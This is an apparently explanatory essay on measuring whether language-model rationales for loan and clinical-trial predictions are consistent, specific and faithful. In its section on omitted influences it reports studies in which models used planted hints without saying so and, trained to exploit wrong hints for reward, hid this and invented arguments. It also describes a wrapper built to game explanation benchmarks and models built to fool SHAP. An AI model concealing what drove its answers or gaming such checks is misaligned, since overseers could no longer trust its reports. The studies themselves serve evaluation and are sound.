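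Average consistency rose from 66.7% to 73.3% on the four sets of questions used in training, a relative gain of 10.0%. On seven other sets it rose from 76.1% to 79.4%, which Chen and colleagues report as a relative gain of 4.5%. For reworded questions, it rose from 73.7% to 77.1%. Chen and colleagues write that every set improved on both kinds of question, but their table shows that consistency on reworded questions fell from 73.9% to 72.3% in one set.

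The gains in consistency had essentially no correlation with the gains in accuracy (0.001). This makes sense because a model that claims all birds fly but denies that penguins do can become consistent either by dropping the general claim or by claiming that penguins fly. Chen and colleagues illustrate a consistent training answer with the claim that all birds can fly, so penguins can fly. In a smaller trial where LLaMA-2 wrote its own training data, consistency rose by 4.4% and accuracy fell by 5.4%.

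Sometimes each rationale seems fine on its own, and the problem appears only when two are compared. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models 4,834 pairs of reversed questions, such as whether X is south of Y and whether Y is south of X. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered that a river in India is not south of a salt flat in Argentina, on the grounds that they are in different hemispheres. When the question was reversed, it usually answered no again, this time on the grounds that "south of" means little for places on different continents. In other pairs, models changed the facts between answers, for example by giving the same film two release dates.

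Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair only if the model's answers were systematically lopsided over ten attempts at each question. The share of pairs that met this test ranged from 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning to 13% for GPT-4o-mini. These models are now old, but the method still works and is easy to apply to loans. An evaluator can ask a model whether applicant X is riskier than applicant Y, swap the names, and compare the reasons as well as the answers.

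### Stable but empty, stable but wrong

Rationales can be consistent and still be useless. Suppose a model gives the same rationale for every loan file: "This estimate reflects the applicant's overall financial profile." That rationale would stay the same across runs and rewordings, contain no contradictions, and fit any percentage, but nothing in it would depend on the applicant.

Similarity to a reference text may not expose such a phrase either. *What Are We Actually Decoding?* (2026), a study of recovering language from brain recordings, scored fixed outputs that ignored the recordings. These outputs still got appreciable scores for embedding similarity, because generic, fluent fragments overlap with almost any text.

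The ICC has some protection against this problem because it takes the differences between cases into account. If a model gave every applicant about 18%, with a little random variation, B would be no larger than W on average and the ICC would be near zero. Jaccard similarity has no such protection, so the evaluator has to add it:

case-specific stability = average overlap between runs on the same case − average overlap between different cases

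For the stock phrase, both averages are 1, so the result is 0. The same subtraction would show how much of the anxiety keywords' stability came from "erm", which a model can cite for almost any speaker. In the debt-ratio test, a model that always answers 18% never lowers its estimate when the ratio rises, so an evaluator should also count how often the estimate goes up.

A rationale can be specific to the case and stable but still false, and rerunning the model reveals only errors that vary between runs. The language model in Pratama and Tseng's audit always chose the most probable next word, so it would produce the same explanation every time. That explanation, which Pratama and Tseng call "reproducibly wrong", reversed the direction of three factors.

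Agreement between different models is somewhat stronger evidence, but only if they reach their answers independently. When Pal and colleagues gave several models the same reasoning about clinical calculations, the models agreed more often, even on wrong answers. GPT-OSS-20B got 43% of the calculations right with its own reasoning, but only 26% with reasoning from the weaker OpenThinker-7B.

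## Does the rationale reflect what produced the number?

Suppose two lenders' models both predict an 18% chance of default for the applicant in the loan example, and both write rationale A, which cites the debt burden, the late payments and the steady job. One of them, the three-factor model, bases its estimates on those facts. The other, the postcode model, uses only where the applicant lives. The same rationale is therefore faithful when the three-factor model writes it but not when the postcode model does.

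### Scores that ignore the model

Most of the scores in the previous sections would be equal for these two models. An evaluator needs the file and the rationale to count terms, check facts against the file or compare reasons with an expert's list, but does not have to run the model. Checking whether the rationale agrees with the number also requires the number, but both models gave 18%.

*Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a principle of "model relativism", under which a metric should not always prefer the same explanation when the model changes. The paper studies explanations that give each feature in a table a positive or negative weight. Evaluators often compare these explanations with a fixed ideal. In image recognition, for example, they often give credit for pointing to the "correct" part of a picture, whether or not the model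 used that part. A list of lenders' criteria is also a fixed ideal, because it doesn't change with the model that made the prediction.

Scoring an explanation against an ideal taken from the model itself doesn't always help. In one example, a model adds 0.7 times one feature to 0.3 times another. Several common metrics compare only the signs and ranking of the weights, so any explanation in which both weights are positive and the first is larger gets a perfect score. The same explanations would also get perfect scores for a model with weights of 0.99 and 0.01, which almost ignores the second feature, and for one with weights of 0.99 and 0.98, which uses both about equally.

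The argument about feature weights also applies to prose. If x is the file, e the rationale and m the model, a score computed from the text has the form q(x, e), so it stays the same when the model changes but x and e do not. A measure of faithfulness must also depend on the model, so it needs the form q(x, m, e).

In practice, models' average text scores differ because the models write different rationales. These differences could be indirect evidence of faithfulness if well-grounded rationales were generally more faithful, but researchers could establish that only by running the models and measuring faithfulness some other way.

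### Deleting the cited evidence

One way to bring the model in is to delete the facts that a rationale cites and see whether the prediction changes. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, proposed two measures for this. They use "rationale" to mean passages selected from the input, so r below stands for the cited passages. m(x) is the probability that the model gives its original answer when it reads the whole input x:

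comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

A high comprehensiveness score means the model became less confident without the cited passages. A low sufficiency score means those passages alone were nearly enough to produce the original probability, so lower is better, despite the name.

Shen (2026), in *SAE-Audit*, adapted both measures to numerical predictions by ignoring the direction of the change. With f(x) as the model's number:

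comp(r) = average of |f(x) − f(x without r)|

suff(r) = average of |f(x) − f(r alone)|

Ignoring the direction of the change makes sense because evidence can raise or lower an estimate. But when the evaluator deletes all the cited facts at once, opposing effects can cancel out. Suppose the debt burden adds 7 points to the applicant's risk, the late payments add 4 and the steady job subtracts 3. Deleting all three changes the estimate by only 8 points, although the separate effects add up to 14. Deleting one cited fact at a time would avoid this.

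The 8 points also mean little without a comparison. A language model's estimate may move whenever text disappears, and longer deletions usually remove more information. A rationale that quoted the entire file would get an excellent score on both measures. The evaluator therefore repeats the test with random passages of the same total length, r̃, and calculates two ratios:

deletion ratio = comp(r̃) in the denominator, or comp(r) / comp(r̃)

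keep-only ratio = suff(r̃) / suff(r)

If deleting the cited passages changes the estimate by 8 points and deleting random passages changes it by 4, the deletion ratio is 8 / 4 = 2. If the estimate changes by 2 points when only the cited passages are kept and by 6 when only random ones are kept, the keep-only ratio is 6 / 2 = 3. A ratio of 1 would mean that the cited passages mattered no more than random ones.

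The result can also depend on how much text the evaluator deletes. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) follows DeYoung and colleagues in deleting the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words in turn and averaging the results. This works for methods that rank every word. A written rationale usually cites a few facts without ranking the rest of the file, so it is more practical to match the length of the random passages to that of the cited ones.

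### Clinical trials with the evidence removed

Shen used these ratios to test rationales for predictions of the probability that a clinical trial would end early and the number of participants it would enrol. Two language models, deepseek-v4-flash and GPT-5.6-terra, read each trial's protocol as registered before the trial began. They made a prediction for each of 250 protocols per task and cited up to five pieces of evidence for each prediction, with word-for-word quotations.

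For comparison, Shen also tested a much simpler predictor called a probe. It detects named concepts, such as "pilot study label", in the internal activity of a small language model reading the protocol. Each concept has a fixed effect on the prediction, so the explanation can state exactly how the number arose. For one trial in patients with septic shock, the probe started from 185 participants and multiplied by six factors, including 0.78 for a feasibility design and 0.80 for the label "feasibility or pilot":

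185 × 1.15 × 0.78 × 0.80 × 0.85 × 0.91 × 0.97 = 99.6

The last factor combines the effects of 19 smaller concepts. The table compares this kind of explanation with the language models' rationales. The figures for direction cover only predictions that changed after deletion.

| | Probe | deepseek-v4-flash | GPT-5.6-terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early ending: change after deleting cited passages | 13.3 points | 15.2 points | 10.9 points |
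| Early ending: change after deleting random passages | 5.1 points | 11.0 points | 9.1 points |
| Early ending: deletion ratio | 2.6 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Participants: deletion ratio | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Early ending: prediction unchanged | 0% | 37% | 14% |
| Participants: prediction unchanged | 0% | 9% | 25% |
| Early ending: change in the expected direction | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| Participants: change in the expected direction | 76% | 71% | 68% |

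For early endings, deleting the cited passages changed deepseek-v4-flash's estimate more than it changed the probe's. Its ratio is lower because deleting random passages also changed its estimate a lot. Ordinary variation between runs may explain part of the lower ratio, since it adds to both changes and pulls the ratio toward 1. The probe's estimate doesn't vary between runs.

GPT-5.6-terra's ratio of 1.2 is especially weak evidence of faithfulness. Shen's random passages averaged only 80% to 89% of the length of the cited ones. If the change in a prediction grew in proportion to the amount of deleted text, that difference alone would produce a ratio between 1.1 and 1.25. Among protocols where the two deletions had different effects, deleting the cited passages had the larger effect only 57% of the time for GPT-5.6-terra and 61% for deepseek-v4-flash.

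The rationales for participant numbers did better. All three methods had deletion ratios between 1.8 and 1.9, and the language models had higher keep-only ratios than the probe (about 1.9 against 1.5). Whether a model's rationales are faithful can evidently depend on what it predicts, even when the evidence comes from similar documents.

In 37% of protocols, deepseek-v4-flash gave the same probability of an early ending after the evidence it cited was deleted. Shen points out that this model used only 14 different probability values, all multiples of 5, so rounding could hide a small change. However, the average change of 15.2 points includes these zeros, so the estimates in the other 63% of protocols moved by about 24 points on average (15.2 / 0.63). Deleting the evidence therefore often either left the model's estimate unchanged or moved it a lot.

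Depending on the model and task, 16% to 19% of the language models' quotations could not be found in the protocol, even after allowing for small differences in wording. The deletion test can't be applied to these quotations because there is no passage to remove, so it covers only part of what the rationales cite.

The probe's explanation is correct by construction, yet its prediction moved in the expected direction only 76% to 79% of the time. One reason is that deleting a passage can remove other concepts along with the one the explanation names. The language models' 68% to 74% therefore looks much less bad than it would if correct explanations scored 100%.

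A faithful explanation can also be implausible. For a rectal cancer trial, the probe matched the concept "listing specific cancer subtypes or anatomical sites" to a line about limited legal capacity. A doctor would reject this as a reason, but it describes what the probe detected.

### Unnatural inputs and repeated information

A prediction can change after a deletion just because the remaining text looks odd. *Challenges and Opportunities in Text Generation Explainability* (2024) warns that shortened sentences may be unlike anything in a model's training data. Replacing words with filler creates another bias, because the result depends on how different each word is from the filler. In the loan example, the model might treat a file with no information about debts as a warning sign and raise its estimate, even though the deleted debts were a reason for a high estimate.

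Random deletions only partly solve this problem. They also create odd text, but deleting the line about debts may make the file odder than deleting the applicant's phone number would.

The opposite error occurs when other text repeats the deleted information. If the file also contains a credit score that the late payments have lowered, the estimate may stay at 18% after the late payments are deleted. Rationale A would then seem unfaithful even though payment history affected the estimate. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) notes that deletion tests cannot distinguish such redundancy from an unfaithful explanation. Researchers can retrain a model on shortened texts to make them less unfamiliar to it, but they would then be testing a different model from the one in use. Shen's probe had the redundancy problem too, since it cited one passage per concept and 42% of the cited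 concepts in the early-ending task also appeared elsewhere in the protocol.

Developers could inflate comprehensiveness scores because shortened texts look different from complete ones. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes a wrapper that detects whether a text is complete or edited and changes the model's output accordingly. On questions about medical trials, the wrapper raised one explanation method's comprehensiveness from 0.13 to 0.61 without changing accuracy on complete texts. The score for randomly chosen words also rose, from 0.05 to 0.65, so dividing by the score for random passages would expose this particular trick.

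Rawal and colleagues' method, AXE, uses real cases instead of edited inputs. It takes the features that an explanation names as most important and finds the cases most similar on those features. It then checks whether the model's outputs for those cases predict its output for the case in question. For rationale A, the evaluator would look up other applicants with similar debts, late payments and time in the job. If the model gave most of them about 18%, those facts would be good predictors of its estimates. The postcode model's estimates for those applicants would probably vary widely.

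Rawal and colleagues tested AXE on models that decided by sex or race but were designed to fool SHAP and another common explanation method. One was a credit model that favoured men. In all ten set-ups, AXE gave explanations naming the true feature a higher average score than those naming a decoy. Two metrics that alter the inputs failed 10 of their 20 checks.

Correlated facts could still make AXE's scores misleading. If income varied closely with postcode, similar incomes would predict the postcode model's estimates well, and an explanation that named income would get a high score although the model never used it. To find out which of the two the model used, an evaluator needs applicants whose income and postcode don't follow the usual pattern.

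### Predicting the model's other estimates

Simulatability scores record how much a rationale improves an observer's predictions of the model's outputs. These gains are hard to compare across tasks, because an observer who is already 95% accurate can gain only 5 points. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* therefore divides the gain by the largest gain possible:

normalised simulatability gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

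Suppose an observer predicts 70% of a model's answers correctly without its rationales and 79% with them. The observer has gained 9 of a possible 30 points, so the normalised gain is 30%. If the observer had started at 40%, the same 9 points would be a normalised gain of 15%. A rise from 95% to 96.5% also gives a normalised gain of 30%, but in a test of 200 questions that is only three more correct predictions, so scores from a high starting point need large samples.

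The researchers calculated this gain for 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Each model answered yes-or-no questions on topics such as heart disease, income and staff turnover, or chose between two actions in a moral dilemma. The researchers paired each case with a similar one from the same dataset that differed in at most two features, which avoids the strange inputs that deletion creates. Five other language models acted as observers on 7,000 pairs.

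Explanations raised accuracy for every model, by 3.8 to 10.8 points, and the normalised gain ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%. Averaged over the models, the normalised gain was 42.8% for diabetes but only 6.0% for the moral dilemmas. Part of the remaining gap comes from models that answer the same question differently on different runs. For Qwen3-32B, an observer who always knew the model's most likely answer would have reached only 77.8%, compared with 35.6% using its explanations.

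Some explanations misled all five observers, at a rate of about 15% for the smallest Qwen model and 6% to 9% for the larger and commercial models in the researchers' table. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue straight and kill four men, explaining that it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve, again killing the men, so its stated principle did not predict its choice.

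The researchers also replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer, and the observers did slightly worse. The normalised gain fell from 30%–36% to 28%–33%, depending on the family, and the differences of 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points were statistically clear. They interpret this as evidence that models have information about themselves that outsiders don't.

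Still, about 88% to 95% of the gain remained after the swap, so most of the headline figure of 11.0% to 36.5% is not evidence of self-knowledge. The shared part could still be true, because two models may judge heart disease in much the same way.

### A version for percentages

Observers in that study had to predict one of two answers. For numbers, an evaluator could use the mean absolute error (MAE), the average distance between the observer's guesses and the model's actual estimates. The following formula is only an illustration of how that might work:

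numerical gain = (MAE without − MAE with) / MAE without

In the table, an observer who knows the model's original estimate of 18% guesses its estimates for four altered loan files. All the figures are invented.

| Change to the file | Model's estimate | Guess without rationale A | Guess with rationale A |
|---|---|---|---|
| No late payments | 12% | 16% | 13% |
| Debts rise to 55% of income | 25% | 20% | 23% |
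| Only one year in the job | 20% | 22% | 21% |
| Different postcode | 18% | 19% | 18% |

The average error falls from 3 points to 1, a gain of 67%. If the model had raised its estimate to 31% for the new postcode, the average error would have fallen only from 5.75 points to 4.25, a gain of 26%. The rationale would still have helped with the other three files, but it gave no indication that the postcode mattered. An evaluator who never changed the postcode would have missed this problem, so the choice of test cases matters as much as the formula.

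Here too, observers may be unable to guess perfectly. If the model's own estimates vary by an average of 1 point between runs, no observer can expect an error below about 1 point, and the evaluator should report that limit alongside the gain.

### Human observers and plainer explanations

People seem to gain much less from explanations than language models do. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. The volunteers saw GPT-4's answer to one question and guessed its answer to a modified version, first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it.

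The volunteers' accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, a normalised gain of about 5%. That is about 15 more correct answers out of 700, which could easily be chance. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. One explanation compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, and a volunteer inferred that the model would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth use this example to illustrate how a persuasive detail can turn a correct guess into a wrong one.

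Language models that took the same kind of test gained far more, about 15 points for the stronger observer and 31 for the weaker one. On questions that people also answered, a language model's guesses matched theirs only about 60% of the time, not far above the 50% expected by chance. A high simulatability score from a language-model observer is therefore not good evidence that people would understand the model better.

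The form of an explanation can matter as well. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth got the gains of 9.9 to 16.9 points when they used a fixed template to name the most influential sentence. When a language model instead rewrote the attribution results as one fluent sentence, the gain was only 1.7 to 2.4 points. Adding the most influential words to the template also reduced the gain, to between 8 and 9 points.

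Including three influential sentences instead of one raised the average gain from 13.8 to 16.9 points. The observers apparently benefited from the content of the passage itself, and the fluent rewrite may have left out details they needed. For a loan applicant, the equivalent of the template would quote the two or three most heavily weighted facts from the file.

### Does the model follow its stated rule?

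A rationale sometimes gives a rule precise enough to apply to other cases, which allows a more direct check than asking an observer to guess. In Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026), *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, Claude Opus 4.6 saw 60 labelled points on a plane and had to label a grid of 400 others. The points formed patterns such as circles, spirals and checkerboards. The model also explained the rule it had used, and the researchers drew the boundary this rule implied.

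In 6 of 20 tasks, both the predictions and the explanation matched the true pattern. In 4 tasks, the predictions largely matched it but the explanation did not. In the other 10, neither matched.

The 4 mixed cases are the clearest evidence of unfaithful explanations, because a rule with the wrong boundary could not have produced mostly correct predictions. The 10 double failures are harder to interpret, because a model that applied a bad rule and described it accurately would also get both the predictions and the explanation wrong. Garnelo and Czarnecki compared the explanations with the true pattern, not with the model's own predictions.

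Even the 6 successes don't show that the model used its stated rule. Across all 20 tasks, its labels agreed 91.0% of the time with a simple method that copies the label of the nearest known point. A model could label points by comparing them with known points nearby, notice afterwards that they form a circle, and report a rule about a circle. The rule would then predict the labels well without describing how the model chose them.

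The tasks were small and artificial, with category labels, and the explanations came from one model, so the 6 in 20 is not a general rate of faithful explanation. But the method suits numerical predictions. If a lending model gave the rationale that it started from 10%, added 7 points for debts above 40% of income and added 4 for late payments, an evaluator could apply that rule to a hundred other files and measure the average difference between the rule's results and the model's estimates.

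### Influences that the rationale leaves out

All these tests start from what the rationale mentions, but researchers can also start from a known influence and check whether the rationale mentions it. In an experiment Anthropic published in April 2025, researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured answer A. They counted the cases where the model had used the hint and checked whether its reasoning mentioned using it.

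Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. When the hint came with a statement that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer, Claude mentioned it 41% of the time and R1 19%. Reasoning that omitted the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

In a related experiment, the researchers trained models to exploit wrong hints for a reward. The models exploited the hints more than 99% of the time, but in most test scenarios they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. Instead, they often invented an argument for the wrong answer.

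The percentages describe models that newer ones have replaced. Anthropic notes that the questions were easy enough for the models to answer without written reasoning, and that harder tasks might force them to write out more of their real reasoning. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* adds that such tests become less useful as models stop falling for hints. Hints still worked in *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), where versions of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini chose the wrong answer that a hint suggested in 74% to 85% of medical questions. Claude acknowledged the hint in 51% of the cases with a wrong hint, and the other two almost never did.

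Reasoning models acknowledge some types of hint much more often than others. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that they acknowledged 69.7% of influential hints overall, but the rate ranged from 35.5% for hints that appealed to consistency to 79.4% for hints involving unethical access to information. The overall rate is therefore a poor guide to whether a model would acknowledge some other influence, such as an applicant's postcode.

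Which text counts as the rationale also matters. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases where a hint had influenced a model that reasons at length before giving a visible answer. In 55.4% of cases, the hidden reasoning mentioned the hint and the visible answer did not. Neither mentioned it in another 11.8%. In total, the hint was missing from 67.2% of the visible answers but only 12.3% of the hidden reasoning. The researchers identified mentions by keywords, so some may have been passing references to the hint rather than admissions of its influence.

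For the loan file, the evaluator could add a note saying that a colleague estimates the risk at 30%. The effect of the note is:

shift = (estimate with the note − estimate without it) / (noted estimate − estimate without it)

If the model's estimate rises from 18% to 24%, it has moved halfway to the colleague's figure. If that change is well outside the ordinary variation between runs and the rationale still cites only the debts, late payments and job, the rationale has left out the colleague's influence on the estimate.

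### Models that pass one test and fail another

The positive and negative results are compatible because the tests check for different faults. Suppose a third lender's model uses the same facts as the three-factor model but also moves its prediction halfway toward any estimate it finds in the file. It also writes rationale A and never mentions the note. The table shows the results expected for this note-copying model and the other two if the tests work well.

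| Test | Three-factor model | Postcode model | Note-copying model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score the text of rationale A | same score | same score | same score |
| Delete the cited facts | estimate changes | no change | estimate changes |
| Use rationale A to predict other estimates | helps | misleads | helps if the files contain no notes |
| Add a colleague's estimate | no change | no change | estimate shifts, but the rationale omits the note |

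An evaluator who used only planted notes would miss the postcode model's fault, because the notes don't affect that model. Testing on ordinary files alone wouldn't reveal the note-copying model's fault.

The published percentages also cover different kinds of cases. The 25% and 39% in Anthropic's experiment cover only cases where a planted hint had affected the answer, while the normalised gains of 11.0% to 36.5% are averages over ordinary cases with no planted hints. If 5% of a lender's files contained a colleague's note, the note-copying model could never mention the notes and still provide rationales that help an observer with the other 95%. That may be good enough for a lender who wants to know how the model treats typical applicants, but not for an auditor trying to find out whether staff can steer the estimates.

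## Did fine-tuning make the rationales more specialised?

Suppose a lender fine-tunes a model on past loan files, and the model's rationales start to read like a loan officer's. The model may have learned which facts matter for which applicant, or it may only have learned to write like a loan officer. The rationales become more specific to lending in both cases, but they become more specific to the applicant only if the model has learned which facts matter.

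### Four ways to define specialisation

Specialisation in rationales seems to have no standard definition. *From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks* (2025) reports that researchers lack even a standard, scalable way to rank models by their knowledge of a field. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) defines a specialisation score for experts, the internal components among which some language models divide their work. The score measures how far the topics one expert handles differ from the average for its layer, so it can't be used to grade a rationale.

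An evaluator can define specialisation in at least four ways. The easiest to measure is a rise in term density, which is the number of field terms per 100 words after fine-tuning minus the number before. Another is a rise in expert alignment, which *T-FIX* scores against experts' criteria.

An evaluator can also use a blind preference rate. Readers see both models' rationales for the same case, without knowing which model wrote which, and choose the better one:

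preference rate = (pairs won by the tuned model + half the ties) / all pairs

*Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events* (2026) uses a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to judge the reasoning. Across 50 matched cases, Gemini preferred the tuned model's reasoning 84% of the time overall, 92% for medical knowledge and 78% for grounding. With so few cases, the 95% interval for the overall figure is roughly 71% to 92%. The tuned model also predicted better and wrote in more detail, either of which may have influenced Gemini's choices.

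None of these definitions directly tests whether a rationale is specific to its case. A swap test would, though it is a proposal and not an established measure. The evaluator shows a reader one rationale and two loan files, and asks which file the rationale describes. The evaluator then compares models by the share of rationales that readers match correctly, which would be about half if they guessed.

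The two files should be similar, and the model should have given both the same number. If one applicant's risk was 18% and the other's was 60%, a reader could match "a real chance of trouble" to the right file even though the phrase contains no facts about either person. Suppose a second applicant also gets 18%, but has debts of 20% of income, no late payments and six months in the job. Rationale A, which cites debts of 45% of income, two late payments and four years in the job, clearly belongs to the first applicant. The stock phrase "this estimate reflects the applicant's overall financial profile" fits both, so readers would match it correctly only half the time.

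An automatic version can use input grounding, the share of statements that a file supports:

own-case advantage = grounding on its own file − grounding on the other file

Rationale A scores 3/3 − 0/3 = 1. Rationale B scores 1/3 − 0/3 = 0.33, because none of its statements is true of the second applicant. The table shows the values the measures would take if the base model wrote A and the tuned model wrote B.

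| Measure | Base model (A) | Tuned model (B) |
|---|---|---|
| Credit terms per 100 words | 0 | 22 |
| Expert alignment | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| Own-case advantage | 1.00 | 0.33 |

Fine-tuning made the rationales far more specialised by term density but less specialised by the other two measures. The swap test has a limitation too, because a rationale that copied out the whole loan file would pass perfectly without giving any reason for the 18%. The swap test is therefore best reported together with expert alignment.

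### Setting up a fair comparison

Both models should explain the same cases, all kept out of the training data, because the tuned model might otherwise repeat rationales it has memorised. The models should also get the same prompt, length limit and sampling settings. A model that can write 200 words has more room for details that help in a swap test than one limited to 50, and readers may prefer its rationales for that reason alone.

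Readers should see the two rationales in random order and without labels. The evaluator should first remove any formatting that reveals which model wrote each one, for example if the tuned model always starts with "Risk assessment:".

Both models will use more financial terms for a complicated business loan than for a car loan, so their scores should be compared file by file. Subtracting the base model's score from the tuned model's score for the same file removes most of that variation.

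A bootstrap then estimates how much the average difference depends on which files were in the test. Suppose there are 100 files, and the average difference is 1.8 terms per 100 words with a standard deviation of 3.0. A program draws 100 of the differences at random, putting each one back before the next draw, so some files appear more than once and others not at all. It averages them, repeats the procedure 10,000 times, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages, which would be about 1.2 to 2.4 here.

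The program should draw whole files rather than single ratings. If three loan officers each rate the same ten files, there are 30 ratings but only ten cases. Treating the three ratings of an unusual file as independent evidence would make the interval too narrow.

The evaluator should also split the results by prediction error, because readers may mark down a rationale when the number beside it looks wrong. Here are invented results for 100 pairs:

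| More accurate prediction | Pairs | Readers prefer the tuned model's rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned model's | 40 | 36 |
| Base model's | 10 | 2 |
| About equal | 50 | 26 |
| All | 100 | 64 |

The overall preference rate is 64%, but it is only 52% when the predictions are about equally accurate. In this example, most of the apparent improvement in the rationales comes from more accurate predictions.

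Prediction error is easy to measure for a trial's sample size but not for a single loan, because an applicant's repayment doesn't show that a predicted 18% chance of default was wrong. The evaluator could compare each prediction with the default rate among many similar applicants, or give both models the same number and ask each to explain it. Using the same number removes differences in accuracy, but at least one model may then be explaining a number it would not have chosen.

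### What a glossary can achieve without training

Comparing the base model with the tuned model shows that the rationales changed, but not whether training was necessary to change them. Adding two more models to the comparison helps to settle that.

One comparison is the base model with a glossary of field terms and a few example rationales in its prompt. If it writes the same kind of text as the tuned model, the lender could have got that text without any training. The other comparison is a model fine-tuned on the same files with the numbers but without written rationales. If its rationales improve as much as the tuned model's, the improvement comes from learning the task, not from imitating anyone's explanations.

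Suppose the evaluator counts these credit terms per 100 words:

| Model | Terms per 100 words |
|---|---|
| Base model | 1.2 |
| Base model with a glossary | 2.9 |
| Tuned model | 3.0 |

Fine-tuning raised the density by 1.8 terms per 100 words, and the glossary raised it by 1.7. If a typical rationale has 80 words, the tuned model uses one more term than the glossary model in about every twelve rationales, a difference too small for a loan officer to notice.

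Given these figures, term density is no evidence that training was needed. The tuned model may still have improved in ways that a term count can't detect. If readers in the swap test matched 70% of the base model's rationales, 71% of the glossary model's and 84% of the tuned model's, the tuned model would be writing more specifically about each applicant. If all three scored about 70%, the evaluator would have evidence only of a change in vocabulary, which the glossary can produce without training.

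Real models respond to prompts about as strongly as in this example. In *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems* (2026), prompting alone increased the number of words from the target field by 3.7 per 100 for a LLaMA model, 1.9 for a Qwen model and 3.1 for Phi-4. The text was general writing rather than rationales. The researchers removed the words of their instructions from the word lists so that a model couldn't raise its count by repeating its prompt.

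An evaluator who supplies a glossary can take a similar precaution by putting half the terms in the prompt and counting only the other half. If the density of the unlisted terms rises, the model is writing more like a specialist and not just copying the list.

### The credit study

The closest real example to the lender's comparison is in *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making* (Cheng, Wang and Ghose, 2026). They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to approve or deny American mortgage applications from 2024 and to explain each decision to loan officers or applicants. The predictions are yes or no rather than percentages, but comparing the raw and tuned rationales would work the same way.

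Training had three stages. First, the model learned to imitate explanations and decisions that GPT-5 wrote for 30,000 applications. When GPT-5 made the wrong decision, the researchers told it so and had it write a new explanation as if for the first time. Since there are only two possible decisions, this revealed the right one, so some of the training explanations were written to justify a known outcome.

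In the second stage, the model wrote a group of complete answers for each of 15,000 applications. Each answer consisted of reasoning, then an explanation, then a decision. A correct decision earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one earned 0, and training made an answer more or less likely according to its advantage:

advantage = reward − average reward in the group

If six answers out of eight are correct, the average reward is 0.75. Each correct answer then has an advantage of 0.25 and each wrong one has −0.75. The reward applies to the whole answer, so training favours explanations that lead to correct decisions. But the reward doesn't depend on whether the explanation is true, so a false explanation followed by a correct decision gets the full reward.

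The third stage used 1,000 applications to make the messages for applicants more polite and easier to read, while keeping the part of the model that handles decisions fixed.

On new applications, accuracy with the prompt for loan officers rose from 62.7% to 84.5% after fine-tuning, and the F1 score from 0.723 to 0.897. The raw model was a weak baseline, though. Lenders approved about 75% of the applications, so approving everyone would have been more accurate. The researchers also ran the raw model with random sampling and the tuned model without it, which may have widened the gap a little.

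Three loan professionals with 14 to more than 20 years of experience then compared the two models' explanations. Each reviewed ten applications, with the explanations unlabelled and in random order. They preferred the tuned model's in 24 of 30 comparisons. Average ratings from 1 to 5 also rose:

| Rating by loan professionals | Raw model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Focus on relevant risks | 3.4 | 4.4 |
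| Fit between explanation, decision and file | 2.2 | 3.9 |
| How well the explanation conveys the reason | 2.4 | 3.6 |

Cheng and colleagues say these averages are based on 30 observations. But all six are multiples of 0.1, which would be an unlikely coincidence if each averaged 30 whole-number ratings. The reported p-values also fit about ten observations per model better than 30. The ratings may therefore rest on less evidence than the preference count does.

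The professionals saw each model's decision along with its explanation, and the results are not split by whether the decisions were correct. It is possible to estimate how much this matters. Suppose the reviewers always preferred the explanation with the correct decision when only one model was correct, and otherwise chose at random. The expected preference rate would then be:

1/2 + (tuned accuracy − raw accuracy) / 2 = 0.5 + (0.845 − 0.627) / 2 = 0.61

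That is about 18 of the 30 comparisons, if the chosen applications were typical of the test data. Better decisions could therefore explain some of the tuned model's lead, but probably not all of it. But with three reviewers and 30 comparisons, the gap between 18 and 24 is only moderately strong evidence that the explanations themselves were better.

One published example shows why it is hard to judge a model's explanation separately from its decision. A borrower in Ohio with an income of $42,000 applied for a $205,000 loan to refinance a home. The raw model approved the loan. The tuned model denied it on the grounds that the income could not support the debt under lending guidelines. The real lender had also denied it. The tuned model's explanation is more technical and gives a reason specific to the application. But a reviewer who thought the loan should be denied would prefer that explanation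 no matter how well the raw model had explained its approval.

### What the consumers may have preferred

Cheng and colleagues also had 108 online participants compare messages written for applicants. The participants preferred the tuned model's message in 418 of 536 comparisons (78%). Its messages scored higher on all seven rating scales. The largest gain was in satisfaction, from 3.69 to 4.45 out of 5, and the smallest was in fairness, from 4.18 to 4.55.

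The participants chose the message they would rather receive if they were the applicant, and most people would rather receive an approval. The tuned model probably approved many more applications. Its approval rate can be worked out from the reported precision (the share of its approvals that were correct) and recall (the share of approvable loans that it approved):

approval rate = recall × share of loans that lenders approved / precision

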